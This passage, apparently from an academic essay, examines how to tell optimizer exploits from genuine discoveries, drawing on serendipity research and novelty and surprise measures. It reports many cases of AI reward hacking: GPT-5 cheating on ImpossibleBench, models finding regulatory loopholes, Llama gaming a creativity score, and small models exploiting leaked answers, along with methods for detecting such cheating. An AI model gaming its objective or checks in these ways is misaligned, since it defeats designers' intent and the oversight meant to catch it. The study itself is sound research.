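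One of the tasks is to design an electricity tariff that reduces demand at peak times without cutting off critical uses. The requirement to protect critical uses is fixed, and it blocks the easiest exploit, which is to make power so expensive that hospitals can't afford it. Ten doctoral students and a language model judged the results for novelty and usefulness. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the transformational search did best of the methods compared on this task and on one about controlling traffic over a one-lane bridge. But on a separate benchmark of 100 scientific problems, run with a different model, the best method was an exploratory search, which leaves *R* unchanged. The evidence from the bridge and tariff tasks is slight, because each method produced only ten solutions per task and the scores measured creativity, not how often a solution defeated the purpose of the task.

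The larger difficulty is that somebody has to decide what goes into *H*. If nobody had listed heating as a critical use, a tariff that left poor households without heating would satisfy the requirement by exploiting the list instead of the score.

The wording of the airline policy allows two ways of dividing it into fixed requirements and changeable assumptions. If the fixed requirement is that nobody changes a flight on a basic economy ticket, the changeable assumption is that the customer keeps the ticket they came with. Replacing it with "the customer may upgrade" opens a new set of solutions, and Claude's answer is a small but successful transformation. If the fixed requirement is instead that people who bought basic economy can't change their flights, the same answer breaks it, and no change to *R* will help.

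*Universe of Thoughts* therefore moves the problem from writing an objective to writing a list of requirements. This helps somewhat, because people who have to sort their rules may notice that a rule they never questioned is only a habit, or that one they never wrote down is essential. But Krakovna and colleagues observed that designers make mistakes over details that never occur to them, and those details won't be among the rules they sort. Having the model sort the rules doesn't avoid this problem, because it would have to judge what the airline wanted, which a disposition to respect intent also requires.

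A model could instead leave the decision to the people who made the rule. Claude might have told the airline that its cabin rules allowed a way around its ban on changes, and asked whether customers could use it. Finding the loophole would have taken just as much ingenuity, and the airline could have decided whether to sell the upgrade or rewrite the policy. In ImpossibleBench, a similar option to hand the task to a human removed most of GPT-5's cheating. But asking takes time, and a customer who needs to travel to a funeral may not be able to wait for the answer.

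## When an unintended result is later judged valuable

An airline that objects to Claude's upgrade route could decide a year later to advertise it. The route would be the same, but anyone who thinks creativity requires value would have to say whether it had just become creative, had always been creative, or never was. Serendipity researchers have studied at length results whose value people see only later, though they usually write about discovery rather than creativity.

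### Accidents and sagacity

The English writer Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in a 1754 letter, after a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka. The princes discovered, "by accidents and sagacity", things they were "not in quest of". Copeland (2019) recounts in *On serendipity in science* that some of what they noticed on the road to Persia proved useful when they met a man who had lost his camel. They showed sagacity, or good judgment, by recognizing that their observations might matter and recalling them at the right moment.

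The sociologist Robert K. Merton brought the word "serendipity" into the social sciences in the 1940s. In 1948 he defined the "serendipity pattern" as the experience of observing an unanticipated, anomalous and strategic fact that leads to a new theory or extends an old one. An anomalous fact conflicts with what researchers expected, and a strategic one matters beyond the case at hand. Merton thought Walpole's definition was too narrow, because accidents also help people find what they are already looking for.

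In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2018) used Merton's archive to collect over a hundred examples and sorted them by whether the researchers were trying to solve a particular problem and which problem they solved. The resulting types are named after Walpole, Merton, the science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

| Type | Problem in mind | Problem solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
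| Walpolian | A particular one | A different one | Pfizer tested Viagra for angina and found that it treated erectile dysfunction |
| Mertonian | A particular one | The same one, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove and discovered vulcanization |
| Bushian | None | One that already existed | Horace Wells saw a man on laughing gas hurt his leg without feeling it, and began using the gas as an anaesthetic |
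| Stephanian | None | One that arose later | Hans Christian Ørsted noticed that an electric current moved a compass needle, which later helped others develop the telegraph |

An optimizer always has a target, but these types depend on what the people were looking for. The robot arm that forced open its disabled gripper is Mertonian, because the researchers wanted it to move the box and it did so in a way they hadn't expected. A case that Lehman and colleagues describe is closer to the untargeted types. Kenneth Stanley was breeding pictures on the website Picbreeder, starting from one that looked like an alien's face, when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like car wheels. He soon had a picture of a car, which he had not set out to make. The experience gave him the idea for novelty search, an algorithm that selects whatever is most different instead of whatever is closest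 to a goal. It is hard to say whether this solved an existing problem or a new one, and Yaqub warns that the boundaries between the types are often unclear in practice.

### Recognizing value later

Copeland argues that people can call a discovery serendipitous only in retrospect. For example, the psychiatrist John Cade noticed that lithium made guinea pigs lethargic. This curious observation became part of a serendipitous discovery only when lithium proved effective in treating mania.

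The outcome also depends on more than individual insight. Two scientists, Kellner and Thomas, independently noticed that their laboratory rabbits' ears had gone floppy. Both thought this was worth investigating, but only Thomas pursued it far enough to discover how the enzyme papain affects cartilage. Copeland calls Kellner's side of the story "serendipity lost". A shortage of rabbits, a more attractive project or a mistaken assumption about cartilage can each be enough to end an inquiry. Copeland therefore treats serendipity as emerging from a whole process, often involving many people, rather than as a property of the original observation.

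Exploits can be lost in the same way. William Punch worked with physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model to calculate the energy. The algorithm placed all the atoms at a single point. After the physicists corrected the model, the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Each result had revealed an error in a model they trusted, and a more patient group might have kept using evolution to look for others.

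### Trigger, prepared mind, bridge and result

Corneli, Pease and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling serendipity in a computational context*, break serendipity into parts that a computer might have. Their model has four components:

- The prepared mind is what the discoverer brings to the event, such as knowledge, skills, expectations and unsolved problems.
- The trigger is an event at least partly outside the discoverer's control, which people would not usually regard as an important discovery in itself.
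- The bridge is the reasoning, or the help from other people, that leads from the trigger to the result.
- The result is a new product, hypothesis or use that the discoverer or somebody else judges to be valuable.

The process also requires a focus shift, in which the discoverer comes to see something uninteresting as interesting. If *T* is the trigger, *T*\* is the same trigger once it has caught the discoverer's interest, and *R* is the result, the process is

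*T* → *T*\* → *R*.

George de Mestral's invention of Velcro began when burrs stuck to his clothes on a walk (*T*). Curious about how they held on, he looked at them under a microscope and found tiny hooks (*T*\*). He eventually made a fastener that worked the same way (*R*). Both steps, from *T* to *T*\* and from *T*\* to *R*, depend on preparation. Plenty of walkers had picked up burrs before, so the accident alone explains very little. Reaching *T*\* isn't enough either. Nearly 60 years before Alexander Fleming, Eugene Semmer observed the effects of the penicillin mould and partly explained them, but he did not connect them with the problem they could have solved.

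### An overflow that helped to start a field

In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software to stop planes landing on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to stop the plane quickly but safely. Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

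The solutions created a force that would have torn a real plane apart. The force was too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero, as a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000. Zero force meant no strain on the plane or the pilot, so the solutions earned a perfect score.

The evolutionary algorithm produced the trigger, and Feldt had the prepared mind because he knew enough about the problem to find an instant solution suspicious. The focus shift came when he began to treat the high scores as a sign that something was wrong rather than as a success. He looked for a bug in the algorithm, found none, and turned to the simulator.

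The bridge began when Feldt traced the scores to the overflow. He then saw that evolution, which had accidentally exposed a fault in his simulator, could be used deliberately to find faults in other software. The result was a set of ideas about using evolution to test programs and to clarify what engineers require of a design. According to Lehman and colleagues, later researchers recognized this as important early work in search-based software engineering. In Yaqub's terms, this is Walpolian serendipity, because Feldt was working on brakes and made progress on testing.

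Humans therefore supplied the sagacity at every step after the trigger. The algorithm did evaluate the overflow solution, but only as excellent braking, which was the wrong reason to value it.

The same is true of most exploits that serve as bug reports. Another evolutionary algorithm, playing the Atari game Q\*bert, found a sequence of moves after which the first level never ended and the points kept coming. This raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million and exposed a bug that people had missed in decades of play. The algorithm produced only a very high score, from which people had to infer the fault, whereas a programmer who reports a bug normally describes what is wrong.

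### Experiments that looked impossible

Mario Krenn and colleagues used a search program to design experiments in quantum optics, the study of how individual particles of light behave. Dharna and colleagues report that people first dismissed some of its designs as impossible and later validated them.

The trigger was again a result that looked too good to be true, but this time the suspicion was mistaken. A physicist's prepared mind can be an obstacle in such a case, because only someone who knows a lot of physics would be confident that an experiment can't work. Corneli and colleagues suggest that a mind can be over-prepared. Their example is a researcher who was looking for substances that make blood clot and found heparin, which prevents clotting, but failed to acknowledge its importance for over 40 years.

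The focus shift happened when people began to treat the proposals as possible experiments instead of errors, which took human judgment. The bridge was much shorter than Feldt's. Feldt had to find a new problem for which the overflow was useful, whereas the program had been looking for experiments and had proposed some, so people mainly had to find out whether they worked. The result was the program's own design, so here the program contributed much more than an accident.

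It is less clear whether the program's contribution was sagacity. For Corneli and colleagues, a program's solution is serendipitous only if the bridge to it transforms the problem or the approach to the problem. By that standard, the program was just solving the problem it had been given, and only the people who changed their minds experienced serendipity.

It can be hard to tell at first whether a suspicious result is like Feldt's or like Krenn's. Babak Hodjat's evolutionary system had to learn rules for forwarding a selected input signal, and it found solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters assumed that it had exploited a bug in the scoring, but when they tested a solution on every possible case, it passed them all. The solution needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

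### Could the optimizer do the noticing?

Corneli and colleagues think a program could itself supply more of the process. They describe HR, a program by Simon Colton that invents and tests mathematical conjectures. A new version of HR checked each counterexample it found to see whether it also refuted any older conjecture the program had failed to settle. The stored conjectures acted as a prepared mind, and the check was a simple bridge.

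This seldom worked. In sessions of tens of thousands of steps, a systematic search never settled an old conjecture in this way. A random search did so once in one branch of algebra, a handful of times in another and never in a third. Corneli and colleagues call the conjecture settled in the first branch boring. Still, HR used a result for a purpose other than the one that produced it, which Feldt's algorithm could not do.

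Programs can also help produce serendipity without being capable of it themselves. In 1968 Gordon Pask exhibited a group of moving sculptures that responded to one another's light and sound. Corneli and colleagues conclude that the sculptures could not build a bridge or value a result, but that visitors could, so serendipity was possible only in the larger system that included the visitors. Feldt and his algorithm formed a similar system. A language model that found the overflow, explained it and suggested using it to test other simulators would, unlike Feldt's algorithm, have supplied the bridge as well as the trigger.

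### Does later approval make an exploit creative?

People who come to approve of an exploit may be recognizing that it was creative all along. This is a natural view of AlphaGo's Move 37, which commentators first took for a mistake. People already wanted winning moves, and Move 37 was already good when AlphaGo played it, so only their opinion of it changed. The same is true of an experiment that would have worked on the day Krenn's program proposed it.

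This view is harder to accept when the need is also new. Ørsted's 1820 observation helped solve problems that nobody formulated until about a decade later. If an exploit found today turns out to be useful in that way, whether it is creative now depends on what people will want in the 2030s, so nobody can currently tell.

Another view is that an exploit becomes creative when people come to value it. Copeland's account of serendipity makes this plausible, because Cade's observation acquired a new status without changing in itself, just as a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child. But we usually call something creative partly because of how it came about. If being valued later were enough, a program could become creative years after its developers had deleted it, then stop being creative if people lost interest. Copeland's argument is also about serendipity, which describes how an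 outcome relates to people's intentions and expectations, and it doesn't follow that creativity works the same way.

A third view gives all the credit to the person who saw the use. We credit Velcro to de Mestral, not to the burrs. (Currie and Turner could call the evolution of the burr's hooks creative, but that judgment wouldn't depend on the invention of Velcro.) This view suits Feldt's case well, because software that destroys the plane is worthless and people value the idea he drew from it. It is much less convincing for the optics experiments, where the program itself produced the designs that people first dismissed and later valued. If recognizing a result's worth were enough to earn the credit, the credit for Move 37 would belong to the commentators who eventually understood it.

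People can also mistake someone's contribution for luck. Copeland discusses James Watson's account of finding the structure of DNA, which treats his coming across Rosalind Franklin's images as good luck. Many people now think Franklin was a fellow scientist who deserved credit for her contribution. An optimizer is not in Franklin's position if only agents can deserve credit, but the example shows that calling something a lucky find can conceal the work behind it.

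One test of who or what was creative is whether the result would still be valuable if people learned nothing from the exploit. Feldt's program can't stop a plane, so it was valuable only for what people learned from it, and the creativity was Feldt's. Krenn's program designed an experiment that works even if no one learns anything from the exploit, so the design itself may count as creative, at least for those who don't think creativity requires an agent.

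### Could any exploit be redeemed?

If an exploit counts as valuable whenever some community values it at some time, nobody can ever show that an exploit is worthless, because a later community may come to value it. The value requirement then does not help us decide which exploits are creative.

Copeland's account partly solves this problem, because a discovery isn't serendipitous until a valuable outcome exists. If creativity has a similar requirement, an exploit isn't creative merely because someone might later find a use for it. A critic of the lagoon circuit could no longer say that it could never be valuable, but could still say that nobody has yet shown that it is. We accept the same uncertainty about unsuccessful paintings and neglected theorems.

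Researchers can learn from almost any exploit, but some are also much more likely than others to be useful in themselves. A gripper that can pick things up after its motor fails would be useful in many workshops, while GenProg's sorting program, which returns an empty list for any input, would probably be useful to no one.

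## Whether measures of novelty and surprise can tell exploits from discoveries

A developer whose optimizer produces thousands of solutions a day can't wait years to see which ones people find useful. A formula would help if it gave Move 37 a high score and GenProg's empty list a low one. Psychologists and AI researchers have proposed many formulas for novelty, surprise and creativity as a whole. Most of them separate unusual solutions from routine ones reasonably well, but that doesn't separate exploits from discoveries, because both are unusual.

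### Novelty as distance from earlier examples

The simplest measures describe each solution with a few numbers and ask how far it lies from the solutions that came before it. Novelty search, the algorithm that grew out of Kenneth Stanley's experience with the picture of a car, uses the average distance to the nearest earlier examples:

novelty(*x*) = [*d*(*x*, *y*₁) + … + *d*(*x*, *y*ₖ)] / *k*,

where *y*₁ to *y*ₖ are the *k* earlier examples closest to *x*, and *d* is the distance between two solutions.

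Suppose we describe a robot's gait only by the share of time its feet touch the ground, and three earlier gaits have values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A new running gait with a value of 0.3 is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 away from them, so its novelty, the average distance, is 0.3. A robot that slides on its hips without using its feet has a value of 0 and a novelty of 0.6. A robot that walks on its hands would also have a novelty of 0.6, though people would welcome that gait as a discovery.

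The result also depends on which earlier examples we include. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) allows the comparison set to be either everything in history (corresponding to Boden's H-creativity) or only what one creator knows (P-creativity). Adding the six-legged robot's elbow walk to the earlier gaits lowers the hip slide's novelty from 0.6 to about 0.37.

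### Surprise as a change of mind

Improbable things can be dull. Every frame of static on an untuned television is a pattern nobody has seen before, yet few people would watch for long. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi's measure, Bayesian surprise, avoids this problem by asking how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. If *P*(*M*) is how strongly the observer believes hypothesis *M* beforehand, and *P*(*M* | *D*) is how strongly they believe it after observing *D*, the surprise is the sum over all the hypotheses of

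*P*(*M* | *D*) × log₂[*P*(*M* | *D*) / *P*(*M*)].

This surprise is measured in bits and is zero if the observer's beliefs stay the same. Espírito Santo and colleagues' test for transformation is related, but it considers only whether an example changes a learner's hypothesis, not by how much.

Suppose Robert Feldt had given his aircraft-brake simulator a 1 percent chance of being faulty, and the suspiciously perfect scores had raised this to 90 percent. The surprise would be 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.99), or about 5.5 bits. If a physicist gave one of the designs from Mario Krenn's program a 1 percent chance of working, and raised this to 90 percent after a successful test, the surprise would be the same. The formula measures how far beliefs move, whether the result is good or bad.

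Other measures start from a specific expectation. *Automating Creativity* (2024) distinguishes novelty, which is judged against existing ideas, from surprise, which is judged against what the evaluator expected. It leaves open whether the evaluator is the machine, its developer or a customer. Mary Lou Maher and Kazjon Grace have developed measures in which a program learns from past designs what to expect of a new one. The more the new design departs from that expectation, the more surprising it is. A simple version is −log₂ *P*(*b* | *a*), where *P*(*b* | *a*) is the probability of feature *b* in a design that has feature *a*.

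This version can flag the lagoon circuit in CoastRunners. Many boats score highly and many fail to finish, so neither fact is surprising alone. But if only one high-scoring boat in 64 fails to finish, the combination has a surprise of 6 bits. This version would not flag a boat that won by an unusual route.

The alarm works because someone chose to record whether boats finish, which is what the designers cared about. Recording the intended goal can still be worthwhile. NetHack researchers can easily check afterwards whether a program has won, even if they train it on the score. But this doesn't help with exploits that violate an assumption nobody thought to record, such as which way up a Lego block should be.

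Human judges are also an imperfect standard. *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention biases evaluations* reports that surprise caused by people's divided attention, rather than by the idea they are judging, can bias their ratings of the idea's creativity.

### Simonton's creativity score

In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2012), Dean Keith Simonton combines novelty and surprise with usefulness. He starts from the office's requirements that an invention be new, useful and nonobvious, scores an idea from 0 to 1 on each, and multiplies the scores. Adding them would rate an aeroplane built of cinder blocks as highly creative, because its originality would make up for its inability to fly. With multiplication, a zero on any criterion makes the whole score zero, so an idea that is new and surprising but useless counts as "crazy" rather than creative.

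A later version, in Simonton (2021), *Scientific Creativity*, defines the creativity of an idea as

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*).

Here *p* is the probability of the idea when work on the problem starts, *u* is its final utility as a solution, and *v* is how much the solver already knew about that utility. An idea with *p* = 0.2, *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32.

Suppose an exploit and a discovery were equally improbable at the start of training (*p* = 0.01), and the program had no prior information about how well either would work (*v* = 0). Both do very well on the objective, but the designers wanted only the discovery.

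| Solution | Source of *u* | *u* | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Objective | 0.9 | 0.99 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.891 |
| Discovery | Objective | 0.9 | 0.99 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.891 |
| Exploit | Designer intent | 0 | 0 |
| Discovery | Designer intent | 0.9 | 0.891 |

Only the value term separates exploits from discoveries, so anyone using the formula to tell them apart has to settle the dispute over whose value counts first. Simonton's wording slightly favours the objective, because maximum utility means "satisfying all specified criteria". But Simonton was writing about scientists working on their own problems, with no separate designer whose aims might differ from the objective.

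The prior-knowledge term, *v*, is always 0 for an evolutionary algorithm because mutation is blind, so it doesn't affect the score. But a language model that reasons its way to an exploit may be nearly certain that the exploit will pass the tests. With *v* = 0.95, the exploit's score falls from 0.891 to about 0.045, even if *u* comes from the objective. By this formula, the deliberate exploit is far less creative than one found by blind mutation, the opposite of what defenders of the agency condition would expect.

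Simonton also names the combinations of extreme values. A model that knows a loophole would score well but almost never uses it has a low *p* and a high *v*. This restraint is "irrational suppression" if we take *u* from the objective, but if we take *u* from designer intent, it is "implicit expertise", the kind that stops a physicist from proposing a perpetual-motion machine.

*Creative Outcome as Implausible Utility* (Tsao, Ting and Johnson, 2019) redefines the score as utility multiplied by learning, where learning is how much beliefs about an idea's utility change once somebody has tried it. Feldt's overflow solutions score zero on this measure, however much he learned from them, because they had no utility as brakes.

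### When the measure becomes the objective

If value separates exploits from discoveries, an automatic measure of value could help tell them apart. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) describes a benchmark with automatic graders for usefulness, originality and surprise. But the survey *Creativity in AI* (2024) warns that value requires an outside judgment, which can be faulty or biased and can change over time. Automatic graders and novelty measures also become objectives that a program can game once it is trained to score well on them.

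Peter Whidden trained a reinforcement learning agent to play the video game Pokémon Red, in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before achieving anything important. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded novelty. The program kept a collection of shrunken screen images and compared each new screen with them. If it found no close match, it rewarded the agent and added the screen to the collection.

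At first this worked, and the agent soon left the starting room, but then it stayed in a part of the first town with animated flowers, water and walking characters. Five characters who can each stand in any of 20 places make 3.2 million arrangements, without counting the flowers' movement, so a small area can supply new screens for a very long time. Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that the objective "was better satisfied by watching the flowers and waves" than by going on a journey. He solved the problem by raising the threshold for how much a screen had to differ from earlier ones to count as new.

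A better measure might have avoided this trap. An observer who has learned that the flowers move at random doesn't change their beliefs when a petal shifts, so the Bayesian surprise is close to zero. *Role of Simplicity in Creative Behaviour* (2016) reaches a similar result by comparing how complex an event is to produce with how complex it is to describe. A random string of digits is equally complex to produce and to describe, so by this measure it is not unexpected at all. Dharna and colleagues doubt that changing what the agent observes would solve the problem permanently, though. An agent that detected only the presence of flowers would ignore their motion, but it might find another endless source of novelty in what it could still detect.

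Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, tried to reward value and originality together. If *z* is a request and *x* is a language model's answer, their score is

*s* = λᵥ log *p*(*z* | *x*) − λₒ log *p*(*x* | *z*),

where the two λs are weights. The originality part is high when the model was unlikely to give that answer. The value part is high when a model that sees only the answer could guess the request, on the theory that a good sonnet is recognizably a sonnet.

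The score makes some sense as a measure of existing poems. When Franceschelli and Musolesi asked Meta's Llama 3 for a happy sonnet, it reproduced almost the whole of Robert Louis Stevenson's "My Shadow". This near-copy received the lowest score of all the model's poems. The score also did some good as a training target. After training, the longest passage that the model's poems shared with a collection of about 84,000 older ones fell from 149 word-pieces to 8.

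But training on this score alone also taught the model to exploit it. The model sometimes filled a poem with words associated with the requested tone, and once it wrote only "a poem", which got one of the highest scores. That answer is unlikely, and it makes the request easy to guess. For the kinds of poem used in training, the share that met the line requirements of their form fell from 36 to 8 percent.

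When Franceschelli and Musolesi added a penalty for moving too far from the original model, the share recovered to 30 percent and the tricks became much rarer. They also tested a smaller Llama model that gave ten answers to each question. Training on the score alone raised the number of distinct answers from 4.3 to 8.7 without changing their quality, while adding the penalty gave 7.1 distinct answers of higher quality. The score is therefore useful, provided that something else constrains the model.

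### Novel loopholes in simulated regulations

In a larger study, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) scored the novelty of the exploits themselves. They built 72 simulated sets of rules. They based 32 on real regulations whose loopholes authorities had later closed or courts had restricted, and removed those fixes. Another 20 were invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved the same loopholes to fictional worlds.

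The first model received the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan in ordinary language. A second model predicted what the plan would achieve and scored it. Whenever a plan succeeded through a loophole, the program added a rule against it, and the first model tried again. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. In an airline simulation that gave points for cheap travel, it proposed hidden-city ticketing, booking a connecting flight and leaving at the connection because the longer trip costs less. It also advised passengers to take only carry-on luggage, since a checked bag would go on to the final destination.

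Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that left the model unchanged. In the first, they asked the model for all 60 plans at once. In the second, they kept asking for plans while showing it the growing list of rules. The third was an evolutionary search that combined and altered earlier plans. To measure novelty, they removed near-duplicates and calculated the share of the remaining valid plans that matched none of the known fixes. They report this share for every method except asking for all the plans at once. That method found 53.8 percent of the known historical loopholes.

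| Method | Known historical loopholes found | Novel plans, historical rules | Novel plans, invented rules | Novel plans, fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 12.8% | 34.2% | 32.6% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 11.3% | 28.5% | 24.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 10.9% | 22.3% | 10.8% |

Reinforcement learning leads in every column, but its lead in novelty on the historical rules appears only after filtering. Before filtering, about 9 percent of its plans matched no known fix, compared with about 21 percent for each of the other two methods. The ranking reversed after Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and invalid plans. This filtering is reasonable, since repeating a new idea doesn't add new ideas, but it makes the result depend on a cut-off for how similar two plans may be.

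A plan can also match no known fix because it would never work. A language model rated the plans' feasibility from 1 to 4. On the historical rules, plans from evolutionary search averaged 1.9, while those from reinforcement learning averaged 2.8. The evolved plans were rated the most harmful, but Liu and colleagues think this is because those plans relied on invented details about institutions. They conclude that novelty scores need feasibility checks.

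Feasibility is also not enough to separate exploits from honest ideas. The airline plan also recommended booking seven to sixteen weeks ahead, which is an ordinary way to save money. A plan with only such advice would match no fix and could count as novel, although it would exploit nothing. The automatic matching made a similar mistake. People checked 100 of the matches and agreed with 93, but in three of the seven errors, the matching credited the model with finding a loophole when its plan did what the fix required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes.

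Novelty also depends on whether someone else had the idea first. In a simulation of American drug-patent law, the model's early plans led to rules that resembled a 2003 reform and then a 2013 court decision. Later rules resembled limits that Congress had proposed but not enacted on "product hopping", where a company switches patients to a slightly changed drug to keep its monopoly. These ideas were new compared with the law in force but not new in history, and descriptions of them may have been in the model's training data.

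### Distance from trusted behaviour

Since measures of novelty have trouble telling good departures from bad ones, developers might instead treat every large departure as suspect. They can compare the trained model with an earlier one they trust by adding up, over all possible answers *x*,

π(*x*) × log[π(*x*) / π₀(*x*)],

where π(*x*) is the trained model's probability of giving answer *x* and π₀(*x*) is the trusted model's. This is the formula for Bayesian surprise with two models in place of an observer's beliefs before and after. Franceschelli and Musolesi's penalty is of this kind.

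The penalty worked much less well on the simulated regulations. In three of the historical simulations, the model found 70 percent of the known loopholes without a penalty and 67 to 73 percent across five penalty strengths. One likely reason is that "a poem" is a very odd poem, while a plan for hidden-city ticketing reads like ordinary travel advice. A loophole that people often write about may be quite close to a trusted model's usual behaviour.

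Discoveries, like exploits, can be far from what humans would do. Hardly any human would have played Move 37, so a penalty for departing from human play would have discouraged AlphaGo from making it. A strong enough penalty would suppress most discoveries along with most exploits.

### How much reasoning a solution needs

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) measure effort rather than novelty in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. They assume that a model exploits a loophole because this is easier than solving the problem. A model that has found the answer in a leaked file may still write a page of plausible mathematics, so the length of its reasoning is a poor measure of effort. The researchers therefore cut the reasoning off at various points, force the model to answer, and measure how much reward it gets.

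Suppose Wang and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning after each fifth. An honest model might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, because it needs nearly all its reasoning to reach the answer. A cheating model might earn 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1. The means of these rewards, 0.32 and 0.94, approximate the area under each model's curve of reward against reasoning kept, which Wang and colleagues use as the score. They treat an answer as cheating if its score is higher than the average for the model before training.

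They tested this by training small models on problems with planted loopholes. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. They compared the effort score with a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. They scored both detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are actually cheating with the share of cheating that the detector catches, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On the mathematics problems, the effort score reached an F1 of nearly 1, while the larger language model levelled off at about 0.7. On programming problems with leaked solutions, the effort score reached about 0.6 and the language model less than 0.1. Distance from the starting model did not help detect cheating, because it grew in much the same way whether a model was learning to cheat or to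 solve the problems.

The method works less well when an honest solution is also easy. A model asked to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 may begin by grouping them into 50 pairs that each add up to 101, which gives 5,050. If it then spends a page checking the sum, its score will look like that of a model that cheated, because it could have answered correctly after the first line. Wang and colleagues recognize that overthinking easy problems can inflate the score, and they found that models also rely less on their written reasoning when they can guess the answer, as in multiple-choice questions. This weakness matters for research on creativity because people often call neat shortcuts creative.

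Some exploits also take effort. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, for example by writing 12 as 3 × 3 + 3. Models took longer to learn to use these hints, but eventually earned almost full reward. The reading model more easily caught the use of more complicated hints, because the cheating model had to write out some of the calculation. The effort score is therefore best at catching exploits that take little effort, and would probably miss something as elaborate as CycleGAN's code, even if CycleGAN wrote out its reasoning.

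To calculate these results, Wang and colleagues had to know which answers were cheats. When the answer had been leaked, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model still solved the problem. When the loophole was in the grading, they regraded the same answers with a grader that had no loophole. Both tests are more direct than any measure of novelty, surprise or effort, but they were possible only because Wang and colleagues had planted the loopholes themselves.
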